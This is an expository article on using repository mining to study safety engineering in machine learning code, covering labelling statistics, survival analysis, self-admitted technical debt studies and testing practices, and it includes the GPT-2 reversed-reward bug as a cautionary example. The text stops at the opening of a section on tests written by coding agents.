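# What mining software repositories reveals about safety engineering in machine learning code

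## What repository mining is and what it can show

Repository mining is a research method in software engineering. A repository is a project's stored files and the history of their changes. Researchers collect many repositories, usually from the hosting site GitHub, and use them to measure how developers work, including what they test, which tools they use, and what they leave unfinished. Applied to machine learning projects, the method can help show whether the safety and alignment techniques that researchers publish end up in working software. An alignment technique is meant to make a model or AI system act as its developers and users intend and avoid harm.

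Such a technique depends on a good deal of ordinary code, and ordinary code has bugs. In 2019 a group at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 on human preferences. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe the procedure. People saw four continuations of a text and picked the best one. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their picks. GPT-2 then learned by trial and error to write text with a high value of

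$$s - \beta \left(\log p_{\text{new}} - \log p_{\text{old}}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the reward model's score for a continuation, $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability the model in training gives that continuation, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability the original model gives it. The part in brackets, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes drift from the original model and keeps the output readable.

At some point a refactor (a rewrite of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged) reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. According to the authors, the resulting model was optimized to produce badly rated text while staying close to natural language. The labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was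 innocent. The authors were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post on the same work, suggests a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which a worker pulls to stop the assembly line. Such a mechanism would have let any labeler halt the training.

A short test might also have caught the bug, by giving the reward code one text that people liked and one that they disliked and checking that the liked one scored higher. Safety engineering consists of tests like this one, along with the limits, monitoring, stop mechanisms, documentation and upkeep that developers use to keep a system from doing harm.

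Outsiders know about the reversed reward because Ziegler and colleagues wrote about it. The code they released covers only the simpler version of their method, which has no labelling during training, and it works only with a model about a sixth the size of the one in their main experiments. Anyone mining that repository would therefore be studying only part of the system.

### What a repository records

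Developers save their work in commits, which are sets of changes with an author, a date and a short message. A researcher can use the series of commits to rebuild the project as it stood on a past day. An issue is a discussion thread for reporting a bug or requesting a feature. A pull request is a proposed change that other developers review and then merge into the project or reject. A fork is a copy of another user's project, and a star is a mark of appreciation or a bookmark that any user can add with one click. An import is a line of code that loads a library (a package of ready-made functions). Most projects also list the libraries they need in a dependency file.

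People mostly share trained models on model hubs, sites that host the models' files and documentation. The largest is Hugging Face. *On the Suitability of Hugging Face Hub for Empirical Studies* (Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot, 2023) counted more than 250,000 repositories there in April 2023. Each has a front page (called a card), a list of files with their commit history, and a tab for discussions and pull requests. Hugging Face introduced that tab in May 2022, so there are no earlier discussions to mine there. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compares the site with package registries such as PyPI, from which programmers install Python libraries. Like other packages, a model's package has documentation and dependencies, but it also has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), architecture and training data.

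### Choosing projects and labelling what they contain

Researchers first compile a list of candidate repositories by querying GitHub directly or using an archive of its public events. The archive used in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) held records of 331 million repositories in January 2025. That is too many to study closely, and most are of little interest. Kalliamvakou and colleagues, in *The promises and perils of mining GitHub* (2014), warned that most projects have very few commits, most are inactive, and a large portion are unrelated to software development. Many are personal projects, such as coursework, experiments or copies of tutorials.

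So researchers filter repositories by stars, number of commits and recent activity. Filtering can work well. *Are Game Engines Software Frameworks?* (2020) checked its sample of game engines and frameworks against the same list of perils and found that they mostly did not apply. But a filter also determines what a study can find. *Towards Understanding the Open Source Interest in Gender-Related GitHub Projects* (2023) describes a tool called reaper, which identifies engineered projects by signs of sound practice, such as documentation and testing. If a researcher used reaper to pick projects and then asked how many machine learning projects have tests, the selection would already have determined part of the answer.

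The next step is to extract uses of a library from the code. A plain text search for the library's name also matches comments that mention it, so careful researchers parse the code to find actual imports and calls. They can then use the commit history to find when a call first appeared and, sometimes, when it was removed.

What remains is labelling, since somebody has to decide whether a comment admits a shortcut or whether a project is a product or homework. People can do this by reading. The usual check is to have two of them label the same items and compute Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for luck:

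$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two readers go through 100 comments, each marks 10 as admitting a problem, and they agree on 90 of the 100. That sounds good. But two readers who each marked 10 at random would agree on 82 on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The two of them agree on only 5 of the 15 comments that either one marked.

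Reading is slow, so researchers often train a classifier on a few thousand hand-labelled items and run it on the rest. When a category is rare, false positives can outnumber the real cases found. If 100 of 10,000 comments are real cases, a classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only 3% of the others will produce 387 hits, 297 of them false.

Researchers have recently begun using language models to label repository data. In *A Methodological Framework for LLM-Based Mining of Software Repositories*, De Martino, Castaño and colleagues (2025) searched for peer-reviewed mining studies that used them and found 15, none from before 2024. They recommend starting with a pilot in which researchers write a prompt, compare the model's labels with human ones, and revise the prompt until agreement passes a preset threshold. Researchers then compare several models on a hand-labelled set, run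 the best one on all the data, and check its output for errors and invented content. If the final agreement figure comes from the same items that guided the revisions, it will overstate how well the model agrees with human labellers, so it is better to use a fresh sample.

De Martino and colleagues also gather warnings from earlier work. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the labels. If a commercial model changes or disappears, nobody can repeat the study. The model may also have seen the data during training, which is a particular worry with public code. Few researchers seem to follow a common standard. Only 2 of the 15 studies cited outside guidelines, and 10 of the 22 researchers who answered a survey knew of none or gave no answer. Human labels need care as well. When two team members screened 31 papers for their own review, their kappa was 0.57, below the 0.75 they had set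 as acceptable. They reached 1.00 on the next try, in large part because they had discussed their disagreements.

### From publication to routine use

A published technique goes through several steps before anyone uses it routinely. The table lists each step, the trace it leaves in public records, and the doubt that remains after a researcher finds that trace.

| Step | Trace | What remains uncertain |
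|---|---|---|
| A library exists | A repository; a release on a package registry | Whether anyone but its authors uses it |
| A project imports it | An import line or an entry in the dependency file | Whether any code runs it, since developers often leave unused imports behind |
| The project's code calls it | A function call and its settings | Whether the call belongs to a product, a tutorial or coursework |
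| The call serves a real task | Surrounding code, documentation, deployment files, issues from users | Whether anyone acts on the result |
| Tests cover the call | Test files; automatic checks on each pull request | Whether the tests check the right thing |
| Developers maintain it | Later commits, updates to new versions, replies to issues | Whether a quiet project is finished or abandoned |

Adoption, in the strict sense, is use in software that does a real task. This is slow to measure because someone usually has to read a project to learn what a call is for. A script can count imports in a million repositories overnight, so import counts are common, but they tend to overstate adoption among the projects searched.

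Import counts can also understate how much a technique is used. The penalty in Ziegler and colleagues' formula takes only a line or two of code, so a developer can write it without importing anything. Results also depend on where a researcher searches. *Promises and Perils of Mining Software Package Ecosystem Data* (2023) devotes four of its perils to the boundaries and completeness of the data. For instance, a search of published packages will find other libraries that build on a tool but miss the applications that use it, because few people publish applications as packages.

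### Measuring how long use lasts

When a study measures how long projects are maintained, some are still active when the study ends, so their full lifetimes are unknown. Excluding them removes the most durable projects, while treating the study's last day as their end date understates their lifetimes. Researchers can handle these incomplete durations with survival analysis, whose basic tool is the Kaplan-Meier estimate.

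In a hypothetical study of five projects, developers abandon project A 6 months after it starts, B after 12 months and D after 24. Projects C and E are still active when the study ends, C at 18 months old and E at 30. Statisticians call C and E censored because their total lifespans are unknown, and their ages at the end of the study are only minimums.

At each month in which developers abandon a project, the researcher takes the number still under observation just before, works out the share that carries on, and multiplies the shares together:

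$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of projects under observation at time $t_i$ and $d_i$ the number that end then.

| Month | Under observation | Abandoned | Share that carries on | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 (A, B, C, D, E) | 1 (A) | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 4 (B, C, D, E) | 1 (B) | 3/4 | 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 |
| 24 | 2 (D, E) | 1 (D) | 1/2 | 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 |

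Project C leaves the count at month 18 without lowering the estimate, but it is still counted among the projects that lasted past months 6 and 12. The estimated chance that a project lasts beyond two years is 30%, and the median lifetime is 24 months, the point at which the estimate first falls to half or below. If the researcher had dropped C and E, the median of the remaining three would have been 12 months and the estimated chance of lasting beyond two years would have been zero.

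With five projects these figures are very rough, and the fall at month 24 is based on only two. Larger samples would fix that, but the method would still assume that a project that leaves observation early has the same prospects as one of the same age that stays. These censored projects are often recent, and if developers now abandon projects faster than they used to, the estimate will overstate their chances of survival. The researcher also has to define abandonment, perhaps as a year without commits, but a small library that works may not need any for a year.

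### What public records miss

Most activity on GitHub happens in private repositories, which researchers can study only if the owners give them access. According to It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*, 63% of GitHub's repositories are public, but 81.5% of contributions went to private ones. GitHub's acceptable use policy, as quoted in *Teaching Mining Software Repositories* (2025), lets researchers use public, non-personal information, and only for open-access publications. It is unclear which way the lack of private code biases the results, since a bank may test its models far more thoroughly than a hobbyist does, or it may have rushed them out. A technique missing from public repositories may still be used in private ones.

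A repository's star count is weak evidence of how much it is used. He et al. cite earlier studies that found only a moderate correlation between stars and actual use, and they show that people buy stars. Their detector looks for accounts that star one repository and then become inactive, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories within short periods. On data from July 2019 to December 2024, it flagged 6.0 million suspected fake stars in campaigns for 18,617 repositories. In a test on a known malware campaign, it found 81% of the repositories. The flagged stars are under 2% of the stars in the archive, so they probably have little effect on a broad sample. They are more of a problem for studies of AI projects. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived malware, but AI and language model projects were among the main beneficiaries of the rest, so a study that selects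 "popular AI repositories" by star count will include some of them.

A researcher can also learn little about change from a single snapshot. If 5% of projects use a tool today, that share may be rising or falling. Commit histories let a researcher take the same measurement at several past dates, but only for projects that still exist. GitHub does not preserve deleted repositories, as He and colleagues point out, so past projects look a little more durable than they were.

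Findings also age quickly. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports GitHub's count of pull requests first drafted by an AI agent, a system in which a language model chooses actions such as editing files. These made up 17% of all pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. GitHub treats the figure as a minimum because it counts only agents it can detect. Commits rose from 12.9 billion to 34.3 billion in a year. Among repositories created in 2026, those with a configuration file for an agent averaged eight times as many commits as those without. GitHub claims only a correlation, but a minimum number of commits that kept toy projects out of a mining study a few years ago may now let many of them in. Jones and colleagues also found significantly higher turnover among models on Hugging Face than among packages in traditional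 registries.

### Why fairness and robustness tools are indirect evidence

Much of the available evidence concerns fairness libraries, which measure or reduce differences in how a model treats groups of people, and robustness tools, which test or improve a model's behaviour on altered, noisy or hostile inputs. These are convenient to study because researchers can search code for their names, imports and calls, and because they can leave enough history for survival analysis. Studying them can show whether developers voluntarily adopt a published safety tool and whether they keep it.

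A fairness library may show that a credit model rejects women more often than men with similar finances, but it doesn't measure whether a chatbot does what its user meant. Alignment techniques also reach applications by a different route. A company can apply one in private code while training a model, and everyone who later uses the model gets the effect through its weights. An application built on that model benefits from the technique, but its repository may contain no sign of it.

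Developers also have less incentive to run fairness checks than to train models on human preferences. In the GPT-2 experiments, labelers preferred the model trained on human preferences to the original 88% of the time when the task was to continue a text in a positive tone. A developer might want that improvement even without thinking about safety. A fairness check doesn't improve the product in this way, and it may reveal a problem that delays a release. Low use of fairness libraries would therefore be weak evidence that developers neglect preference training. It would be better evidence about alignment techniques that burden developers without making the product more pleasant to use.

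## Technical debt that developers admit in code comments

Programmers often take a shortcut to get something working and mean to fix it later. In 1992 Ward Cunningham compared this to borrowing money, because the shortcut saves time now but creates extra work later. He called it technical debt. Outsiders find most of it hard to spot because a shortcut can look like any other code. But developers sometimes leave a comment saying that the code beside it is provisional, incomplete or poor, and researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. These comments are easy to collect from repositories, and they record what developers think is wrong with their own work, including tests and checks they have put off.

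Most of these comments are short, and many start with TODO, FIXME or HACK. *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software* (Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) quotes a developer who wrote about a training setting that "300 iterations seems good enough but you can certainly train longer". In another example, a language processing program saves a dummy matrix of zeros, and a developer commented beside it that a proper version would follow once another feature existed.

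Potdar and Shihab made the first systematic study of comments in which developers admit technical debt, using four large open-source projects. *A First Look at the Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* (Islam, Opu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Potdar and Shihab found such comments in 2.4% to 31% of a project's files and listed 62 keywords that tend to indicate them.

### Debt in machine learning code

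In *Hidden technical debt in machine learning systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues drew on the experience of engineers at Google to argue that machine learning adds new kinds of debt to the ordinary ones. A model's behaviour depends on its data, so engineers can't easily isolate one part of a system from the others. Experiments also leave behind old code paths, which may later run by accident. They wrote that as little as 5% of a mature system may be machine learning code, and that much of the rest prepares data or manages processes.

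Bhatia and colleagues used a classifier to find admitted technical debt in the code comments of 318 machine learning projects and 318 other projects, all written in Python and hosted on GitHub. In repeated random samples of 100,000 comments, the median share of flagged comments was 1.9% for machine learning projects and 0.9% for the others. This is the source of the common claim that machine learning code has twice the debt.

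Across all comments, however, the share flagged was 3.5% in the machine learning projects and 2% in the others. A random sample of 100,000 comments from a pool with 3.5% flagged should also have very nearly 3.5% flagged, so the two calculations must have counted different things. In both, the machine learning share was higher, about 2.1 times the other in the samples and 1.75 times overall. Bhatia and colleagues suspect heavier rewriting is the cause, since the machine learning projects changed far more lines per commit, but they don't claim to have shown this.

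Some of the flagged comments had nothing to do with machine learning. Python developers sometimes upload the folder of outside packages their project uses. At least three of the comments that Bhatia and colleagues use to illustrate their categories come from such folders, in the code of setuptools and pip, the standard tools for installing Python packages. OBrien, Biswas and colleagues (2022) noticed the same problem in *23 Shades of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* and excluded these folders, which cut their collection from 85,599 comments to 68,820. If machine learning developers upload package folders more often than other developers do, these folders may explain part of the twofold difference.

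OBrien and colleagues studied 2,641 popular machine learning repositories and labelled 856 debt comments by hand. They sorted the ones specific to machine learning into 23 types in nine groups. The largest group, with 31% of the labels, concerned how the code processes or stores data. Another 23% concerned reliance on other code, and in 17% developers didn't fully understand what they had built or how to build it. In one of these, a developer wrote "FIXME: can I backprop error through both", asking whether training can adjust two parts of a model at once.

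Two of the 23 types come close to safety work. They cover doubts about the quality of a model's predictions and about its reliability, and together they received only 11 of 556 labels. The low count doesn't show that the models were reliable, because a developer who never measures reliability has no reason to write a comment about it.

### The 2026 replication

These studies used code from 2021 or earlier, before most language model applications existed. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) repeated the work of Bhatia and colleagues and added language model projects as a third group. They searched GitHub for projects developed since November 2022 and kept 159, made up of 101 tools or infrastructure projects and 58 end-user applications. They compared these with 159 randomly chosen machine learning projects from Bhatia and colleagues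 and 159 projects without machine learning. They used the same kind of classifier and followed each comment through the commit history.

| Measure | Language model projects | Machine learning projects | Other projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in the current code | 502,592 | 153,602 | 120,791 |
| Share flagged as admitted debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median days to a project's first debt | 492 | 204 | 1,005 |
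| Median days to a file's first debt | 1,144 | 441 | 2,152 |
| Median days a debt comment lasts | 553 | 401 | 776 |
| Removal rate, all debt comments | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Removal rate, first debt comment in a file | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The language model projects had about the same density of debt as the machine learning projects, though they were years younger. Selvanayagam and colleagues suggest that language model developers may be accumulating debt faster and have already caught up, or that they may have learned good habits from earlier machine learning work. The density figures fit both explanations, which imply nearly opposite things about how careful the developers are.

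The gap in admitted debt between machine learning and other software was also smaller than before, a factor of 1.27 instead of two. Selvanayagam and colleagues think this probably reflects a maturing field, but that inference is weak because the comparison group may have changed. They say in one place that the non-machine-learning projects came from Bhatia and colleagues' collection, and in another that they came from a new GitHub search.

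To find out what kinds of debt the language model projects had, two of the researchers classified a sample of flagged comments. They added three types to the existing list:

- Model dependency debt is code that has to wait for someone else's update, as in "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated", where accelerate is a library for running models on different hardware. It made up 11.2% of the classified comments.
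- Model-stack workaround debt, at 6.3%, makes up for something missing or broken in an outside model or the software around it. One developer wrote "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3" (a tokenizer splits text into the units a model reads).
- Performance optimization debt, at 4.9%, is postponed work on making code run faster on particular hardware.

The first two are relevant to safety engineering because the developers can't fix the underlying problem themselves. A project that relies on another company's model has to work around the model's faults until that company fixes them. Only 143 classified comments remained after exclusions, however, so the three percentages represent only about 16, 9 and 7 comments.

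Other percentages in the paper don't match from one passage to the next. The new types make up 22.4% of the debt in most places and 15% in one, but these figures use different totals. Thirty-two comments are 22.4% of 143 and 15% of 211, the number before the researchers dropped comments too vague to classify. Different totals don't explain the mismatches for design debt, which is 14.6% in one passage and 11.2% in another, or requirements debt, which is 11.9% and then 23.1%. Selvanayagam and colleagues also call model-stack workarounds the largest of the new types, though by their own figures model dependency is larger. The three new types clearly exist, but their order of importance is unsettled.

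### Correcting the density for errors

When the researchers read their sample of 377 flagged comments, they found that 166 of them, or 44%, admitted no debt at all. The 3.95% in the table includes errors like these. If the same error rate holds throughout the language model projects, the corrected density is

$$3.95\% \times \frac{377 - 166}{377} \approx 2.2\%$$

With a sample of this size, the margin of error runs from about 2.0% to 2.4%.

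This correction only removes false alarms. The classifier also misses real debt, and correcting for that means dividing by its recall, the share of real cases it finds. Selvanayagam and colleagues didn't measure recall on their own data. OBrien and colleagues tested a similar classifier on 1,255 machine learning comments they had labelled by hand, and it found only 54.2% of the real cases. Dividing 2.2% by 0.542 gives about 4.1%, close to the starting figure. That agreement is luck, because the test included only 35 real cases. The recall could easily be 40% or 70%, which would put the true density anywhere from about 3% to 5.5%.

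Comparisons between groups depend on whether the classifier makes the same errors in each, and nobody has checked this by hand. Bhatia and colleagues found that about 40% of their own sample of 611 flagged comments were false positives or too unclear to use, and they argued that other software would probably have a similar problem. They may be right, but these classifiers learned from ordinary software and may well do better on it. If 44% of the flagged machine learning comments in the replication are false, the real density there is 2.3%. If 29% of the flagged comments in the other projects are false, their density is also 2.3%, and the difference disappears. Error rates can vary by this much, since only about 17% of the comments that the classifier flagged in OBrien and colleagues' test were false.

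A single project can also distort a density. Islam and colleagues read 50,000 comments from Java test code and at first counted 1,024 admissions of debt, but 409 of these came from one project whose software generates code with TODO comments already in it. Removing that project and the comments not in English left 615 admissions, or 1.28% of comments. The replication calculates each density from all the comments in a group, so a few large projects could distort it in the same way.

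Better classifiers may help detect admitted debt, but language models aren't yet reliable at it. Islam and colleagues tried several on their test code comments. Even at their best, the open models missed about half of the real cases, while the commercial ones found most of them but raised many false alarms. An older method that looks for tags such as TODO did better overall.

### When debt appears and how long it lasts

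The figures for when debt appears are less reliable than those for its density. Bhatia and colleagues reported that the median debt in machine learning projects appeared after 10 days, against 1,405 days in other projects. The replication drew its projects from the same collection, but its figure for the first debt in a machine learning project's file is 441 days. Selvanayagam and colleagues attribute the difference to maturity, arguing that by 2025 developers had deleted or settled many experimental files, leaving a stable core in which debt appears late.

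That can't be the whole explanation. If a file from 2018 got its first debt comment after 10 days, the commit history will still show 10 days in 2025. Deleting files could change the median only if the researchers excluded those files, and they say their analysis covers the complete history. New files could raise the median from 10 days to 441 only if they were numerous and very different from the old ones.

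A change in method seems at least as likely. Bhatia and colleagues define the waiting time as starting when the project began in one place and when the file was created in another. Their medians also seem to leave out files that never had any debt. Their survival curve shows more than 70% of files in the other projects still free of debt after four years (1,461 days), so the true median must be longer than that, not 1,405 days. A median that counts only files with debt tends to rise as researchers follow the same projects for longer, because they pick up more files that acquired debt late. The figures for removal have the same weakness. Bhatia and colleagues give a median time to removal of 1.1 years in machine learning projects, but their curve shows 89% of debt comments still in place after two years.

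The replication's language model projects date from November 2022 or later, and data collection ended in early November 2025, so no file in them should have been observed for more than about 1,100 days. Yet the reported median wait for a file's first debt is 1,144 days. Either some projects are older than described or the calculation has an error.

The median of 492 days to a project's first debt is also hard to believe. The classifier flags about 4% of comments, correctly or not. If flagged comments were spread evenly, a project would have a 50% chance of at least one in its first 17 comments, and the language model projects now average over 3,000 comments each. Developers may well write fewer TODOs at the start, and a few huge projects pull the average up. Still, half the projects could go 16 months without a flagged comment only if they had written very few comments in that time. The claim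 that language model projects stay free of debt 2.4 times as long as machine learning projects shouldn't carry much weight until someone recalculates it.

Selvanayagam and colleagues also find that developers almost never remove the first debt in a file. They conclude that early shortcuts become permanent, and they recommend stricter review of new files. But the removal rates in the table can't all describe the same comments. In the other projects, the researchers detected 14,805 debt comments and report that developers removed 55.8% of them, or about 8,260. They also report 10,359 files with debt, and in all but 432 of these, developers never removed the first debt comment. With those 9,927 comments still in place, developers could have removed at most 4,878, or 33%.

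The rate may be low because the count by file ignores comments that disappeared when developers deleted the whole file. Bhatia and colleagues found that 52% of removals in machine learning projects happened that way. If the count does ignore them, the low rate would mean only that developers rarely clean up the first debt in a file they keep, which is a much weaker claim than that the debt is permanent. Removing a comment also doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem, since a developer can delete the comment and leave the code as it was.

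### Debt in alignment and evaluation code

Selvanayagam and colleagues also sorted debt by the stage of language model development the code belonged to. Deployment and monitoring code contained 30% of the debt, pretraining 23%, data preparation 10%, evaluation 8%, and alignment (in this scheme, the stage after pretraining) 4%. The remaining quarter or so was in shared code such as logging and configuration.

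They take the low shares as a sign of low risk. They argue that debt is less likely to build up in alignment and evaluation scripts, and easier to fix, because these scripts run briefly, need modest resources and are easy to change on their own. They conclude that teams can work faster on these stages "with minimal technical risk", and that warning tools should prioritize deployment and pretraining code.

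The shares don't support this, because they aren't adjusted for how much code each stage has. If alignment code makes up 1% of the code in these projects, 4% of the debt would mean four times the average density. If it makes up 10%, the density would be less than half the average. Selvanayagam and colleagues don't count files, lines or comments by stage, so we can't tell which is closer. Alignment code is probably a small share, since much of the sample is chatbots and other applications, many of which simply call a finished model. If the 4% is a share of the 143 classified comments, it represents only about six, and chance alone could put the true share anywhere between 2% and 9%.

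OBrien and colleagues interpreted a similar result more carefully. They found the most debt in code that prepares data but noted that this stage may simply have the most code. Evaluation code had about 5% of their machine learning labels, and model validation had 4.0% in Bhatia and colleagues' sample, so three studies have now found a low share for evaluation. None of the three divided its counts by the amount of code. *PromptDebt* (Aljohani and Do, 2025) didn't either. It reports that 54.49% of the admitted debt in its 93,142 Python files came from code that uses OpenAI's models and 12.35% from code that uses LangChain, a toolkit for building language model applications. OpenAI's share may be high only because so many developers use its models.

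Even a properly adjusted density would cover only the debt that developers admit, and there are good reasons to expect them to admit less in alignment and evaluation code. Developers can only admit faults they notice. Deployment shortcuts tend to get noticed because the service slows down or crashes, but a faulty evaluation script still prints a plausible score. Nobody could have left a TODO about the reversed reward in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiments, because nobody knew it was there. And when no one thought to write a safety evaluation, there is no code to comment on.

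How much debt developers admit also depends on their habits and incentives. *A Taxonomy of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Deep Learning Systems* (2024) cites earlier work which found that developers in industry admit less debt than those in open source, because of company guidelines and worries about their careers. Someone at a company might be especially reluctant to write in a public file that a safety check doesn't work. Islam and colleagues note that test code has fewer comments than other code and that developers generally pay less attention to its quality. If the same is true of evaluation scripts, they will contain fewer admissions regardless of their quality.

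These findings don't show that alignment code is poor, and the scripts may be short and simple, as Selvanayagam and colleagues believe. But OBrien and colleagues have some evidence that debt in evaluation code is not easy to fix. When developers removed it, they typically changed much more code in the same commit than for debt in most other stages, possibly because many models share the same evaluation code. This evidence also rests on few cases, since only 26 of the machine learning labels were in evaluation code to begin with.

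Researchers could test this more directly by collecting the commits that fixed faults in alignment and evaluation code, checking how often developers had already admitted the problem in a comment, and doing the same for deployment code. If developers had flagged, say, a third of the deployment faults in advance but almost none of the alignment faults, the 4% would reflect what developers notice and are willing to write down.

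## What the tests in machine learning projects check

Tests are one of the main ways developers notice faults in their code. A unit test is a small piece of code that runs one part of a program, usually a function, and checks the result. The line that checks the result is called an assertion. For a function that adds 20% tax to a price, a test might pass in 100 and assert that the answer is 120. If a later change makes the function return a different answer, the assertion fails and the developer sees an error message. Many projects run all their tests on every pull request, so developers see the failure before they merge the change.

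Test coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that its tests execute, where a branch is one of the paths the program can take at a decision. Low coverage means that much of the code never runs under test. High coverage is weaker evidence that the code is well tested, because a line counts as covered even if no assertion checks its result. It is weaker still for a learned model, because the same lines of code apply the model's weights to every input. A single photo may be enough to cover all the code of an image classifier without testing how the model handles other photos.

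### Tests with a tolerance

The tax function has an exact right answer, but a learned model often doesn't. Training uses random numbers, so two runs of the same code can produce slightly different models, and rounding adds small differences of its own. Developers therefore accept any result that is close enough. Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, give the usual form of such a test:

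$$|r - e| < a + b\,|e|$$

Here $r$ is the result, $e$ is the expected value, $a$ is a fixed tolerance and $b$ is a tolerance relative to the expected value. About 17% of the test cases read for the study used some kind of tolerance, and all 11 projects had at least one such test.

Suppose a bank's model predicts who will repay a loan. The developers expect an accuracy of 0.90 on a test set of 1,000 people and allow a difference of up to 0.02. Then they retrain the model.

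| | Errors in group A (900 people) | Errors in group B (100 people) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 0.900 |
| New model | 63 (7%) | 40 (40%) | 0.897 |

The new accuracy is within 0.003 of the expected value, so the test passes. But the model now makes wrong predictions for 40% of the people in group B and only 7% of those in group A.

A test like this protects smaller groups less. If a group makes up a share $w$ of the test set and the tolerance is $t$, the group's error rate can rise by almost $t/w$ before the test fails, even if the error rate for everyone else stays the same. Here that is 0.02 / 0.10, or 20 percentage points. The table shows an even larger rise, which was possible because group A's improvement offset most of it.

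The developers could add an assertion that the two error rates differ by less than 5 points, and the new model would fail it. But with only 100 people in group B, a model with a true error rate of 10% in both groups would also fail on about one random sample in nine. The developers would need more data or a looser limit, and someone would have to decide which groups to compare and how large a gap is acceptable.

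### What developers tested before coding agents

Openja and colleagues studied whether developers use the testing techniques that researchers propose. They started with 29,972 GitHub repositories, took the 500 with the most stars, and removed toolkits, projects without a model and projects with fewer than five test files. A final filter on programming language left 11 projects, including a self-driving platform, a speech recognition engine and a drug discovery package. Because of the minimum number of test files, the findings only cover what fairly well-tested projects check.

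Six people read 1,588 test cases (each a group of tests for one component) and labelled the properties each checked. They found 17 properties. More than half of the tests checked the few most common ones, mainly whether the code gives the right output and whether it gives the same output each time.

Bias and fairness tests made up 6% of the tests sampled from recommendation systems and 3.9% of those from computer vision systems, though another passage gives 5% for vision. Security and privacy tests made up 2% of the tests sampled from vision systems and less than 1% of those from language systems. The 6% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data, because the sample has only two recommendation systems and Openja and colleagues list fairness tests in just one of them, lightfm, where the share is 3.8%.

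The fairness label is also very broad. Openja and colleagues included tests for overfitting, where a model learns its training data too closely and does badly on new data. These were especially common in deepchem, the drug discovery package, which had the highest share of "fairness" tests at 6.3%. The researchers also included tests that switch a layer's bias parameter on and off. This parameter is a constant added to the layer's output and has nothing to do with the treatment of people. The share of tests that compare groups of people must be lower than the published figures and may be close to zero.

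There is a similar problem with the figure for data poisoning, an attack in which someone plants bad examples in the training data. Openja and colleagues report that at least 90% of the projects test for it, but the examples they list concern robustness to errors in the training data, which a careful developer might check without thinking of an attacker.

### How many deep learning projects have tests

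Two studies used larger samples of deep learning projects, which train neural networks with many layers. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, collected 9,129 projects from a site that links research papers to their code and found that 68% had no unit tests. Ali, Riganelli and Mariani (2024), in *Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems*, found test suites in 77% of 300 Python projects, 100 for each of three deep learning frameworks.

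The gap is mostly due to the choice of projects. Researchers often publish code to accompany a paper and have little reason to maintain it afterward. Ali and colleagues chose the projects with the most stars after excluding tutorials and inactive repositories. Their sample also includes some general tools such as conda, which installs software packages and isn't a deep learning project in any ordinary sense.

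Wang and colleagues' figure of 32% for projects with tests in their sample may be too high, because they counted a project as tested if it had a Python file with "test" in its name or path. In machine learning, a file called test.py often just runs the trained model on the test data and prints its accuracy. Of the 2,878 projects they counted as tested, at most 864, or 30%, used one of the five dedicated testing tools they list. Some of the rest used the test functions built into TensorFlow, a deep learning framework, but others probably had no unit tests.

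Wang and colleagues then examined 363 of the projects with tests more closely. As a rough substitute for coverage, they measured the share of a project's files that its test files imported. This share was below 30% in 56% of the projects. More than 70% of the unit tests concerned the model's layers or utility code such as data loading. Half of the test files checked inputs and outputs, for example whether a table of numbers had the right shape.

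Developers rarely tested loss functions, which compute the number that training is meant to reduce. This gap is worrying because a program with a faulty loss function can run without an error message. Wang and colleagues describe a programmer whose classifier always reported zero loss and 100% accuracy. He had picked a loss function that is always zero for a model with a single output. A unit test on its value would have exposed the mistake. The reversed reward in the GPT-2 experiments was a similar fault. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers skip these tests because they take their loss functions from established libraries. Relying on a library's tests makes sense for standard training, but an alignment technique often needs a custom reward or penalty that those tests don't cover.

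Of the 300 sampled projects, 128 (43%) had tests that exercise the model itself, which is 55% of those with a test suite. About 1% had security tests. Only 69 projects displayed a coverage figure, and two thirds of these reported at least 80%, but developers with high coverage are presumably more willing to display it. Coverage may be somewhat lower in machine learning than elsewhere. *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025) describes earlier work by Bernardo and colleagues that compared 93 machine learning projects with 92 others and found that the medium-sized machine learning projects tended to have lower coverage.

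### Tests written by coding agents

Agents now draft so many pull requests that it matters whether they also write tests. The studies in this part examine tests that agents write, not tests of agent products. They cover software in general, and although some of the projects may involve machine learning, none of the results is specific to it.

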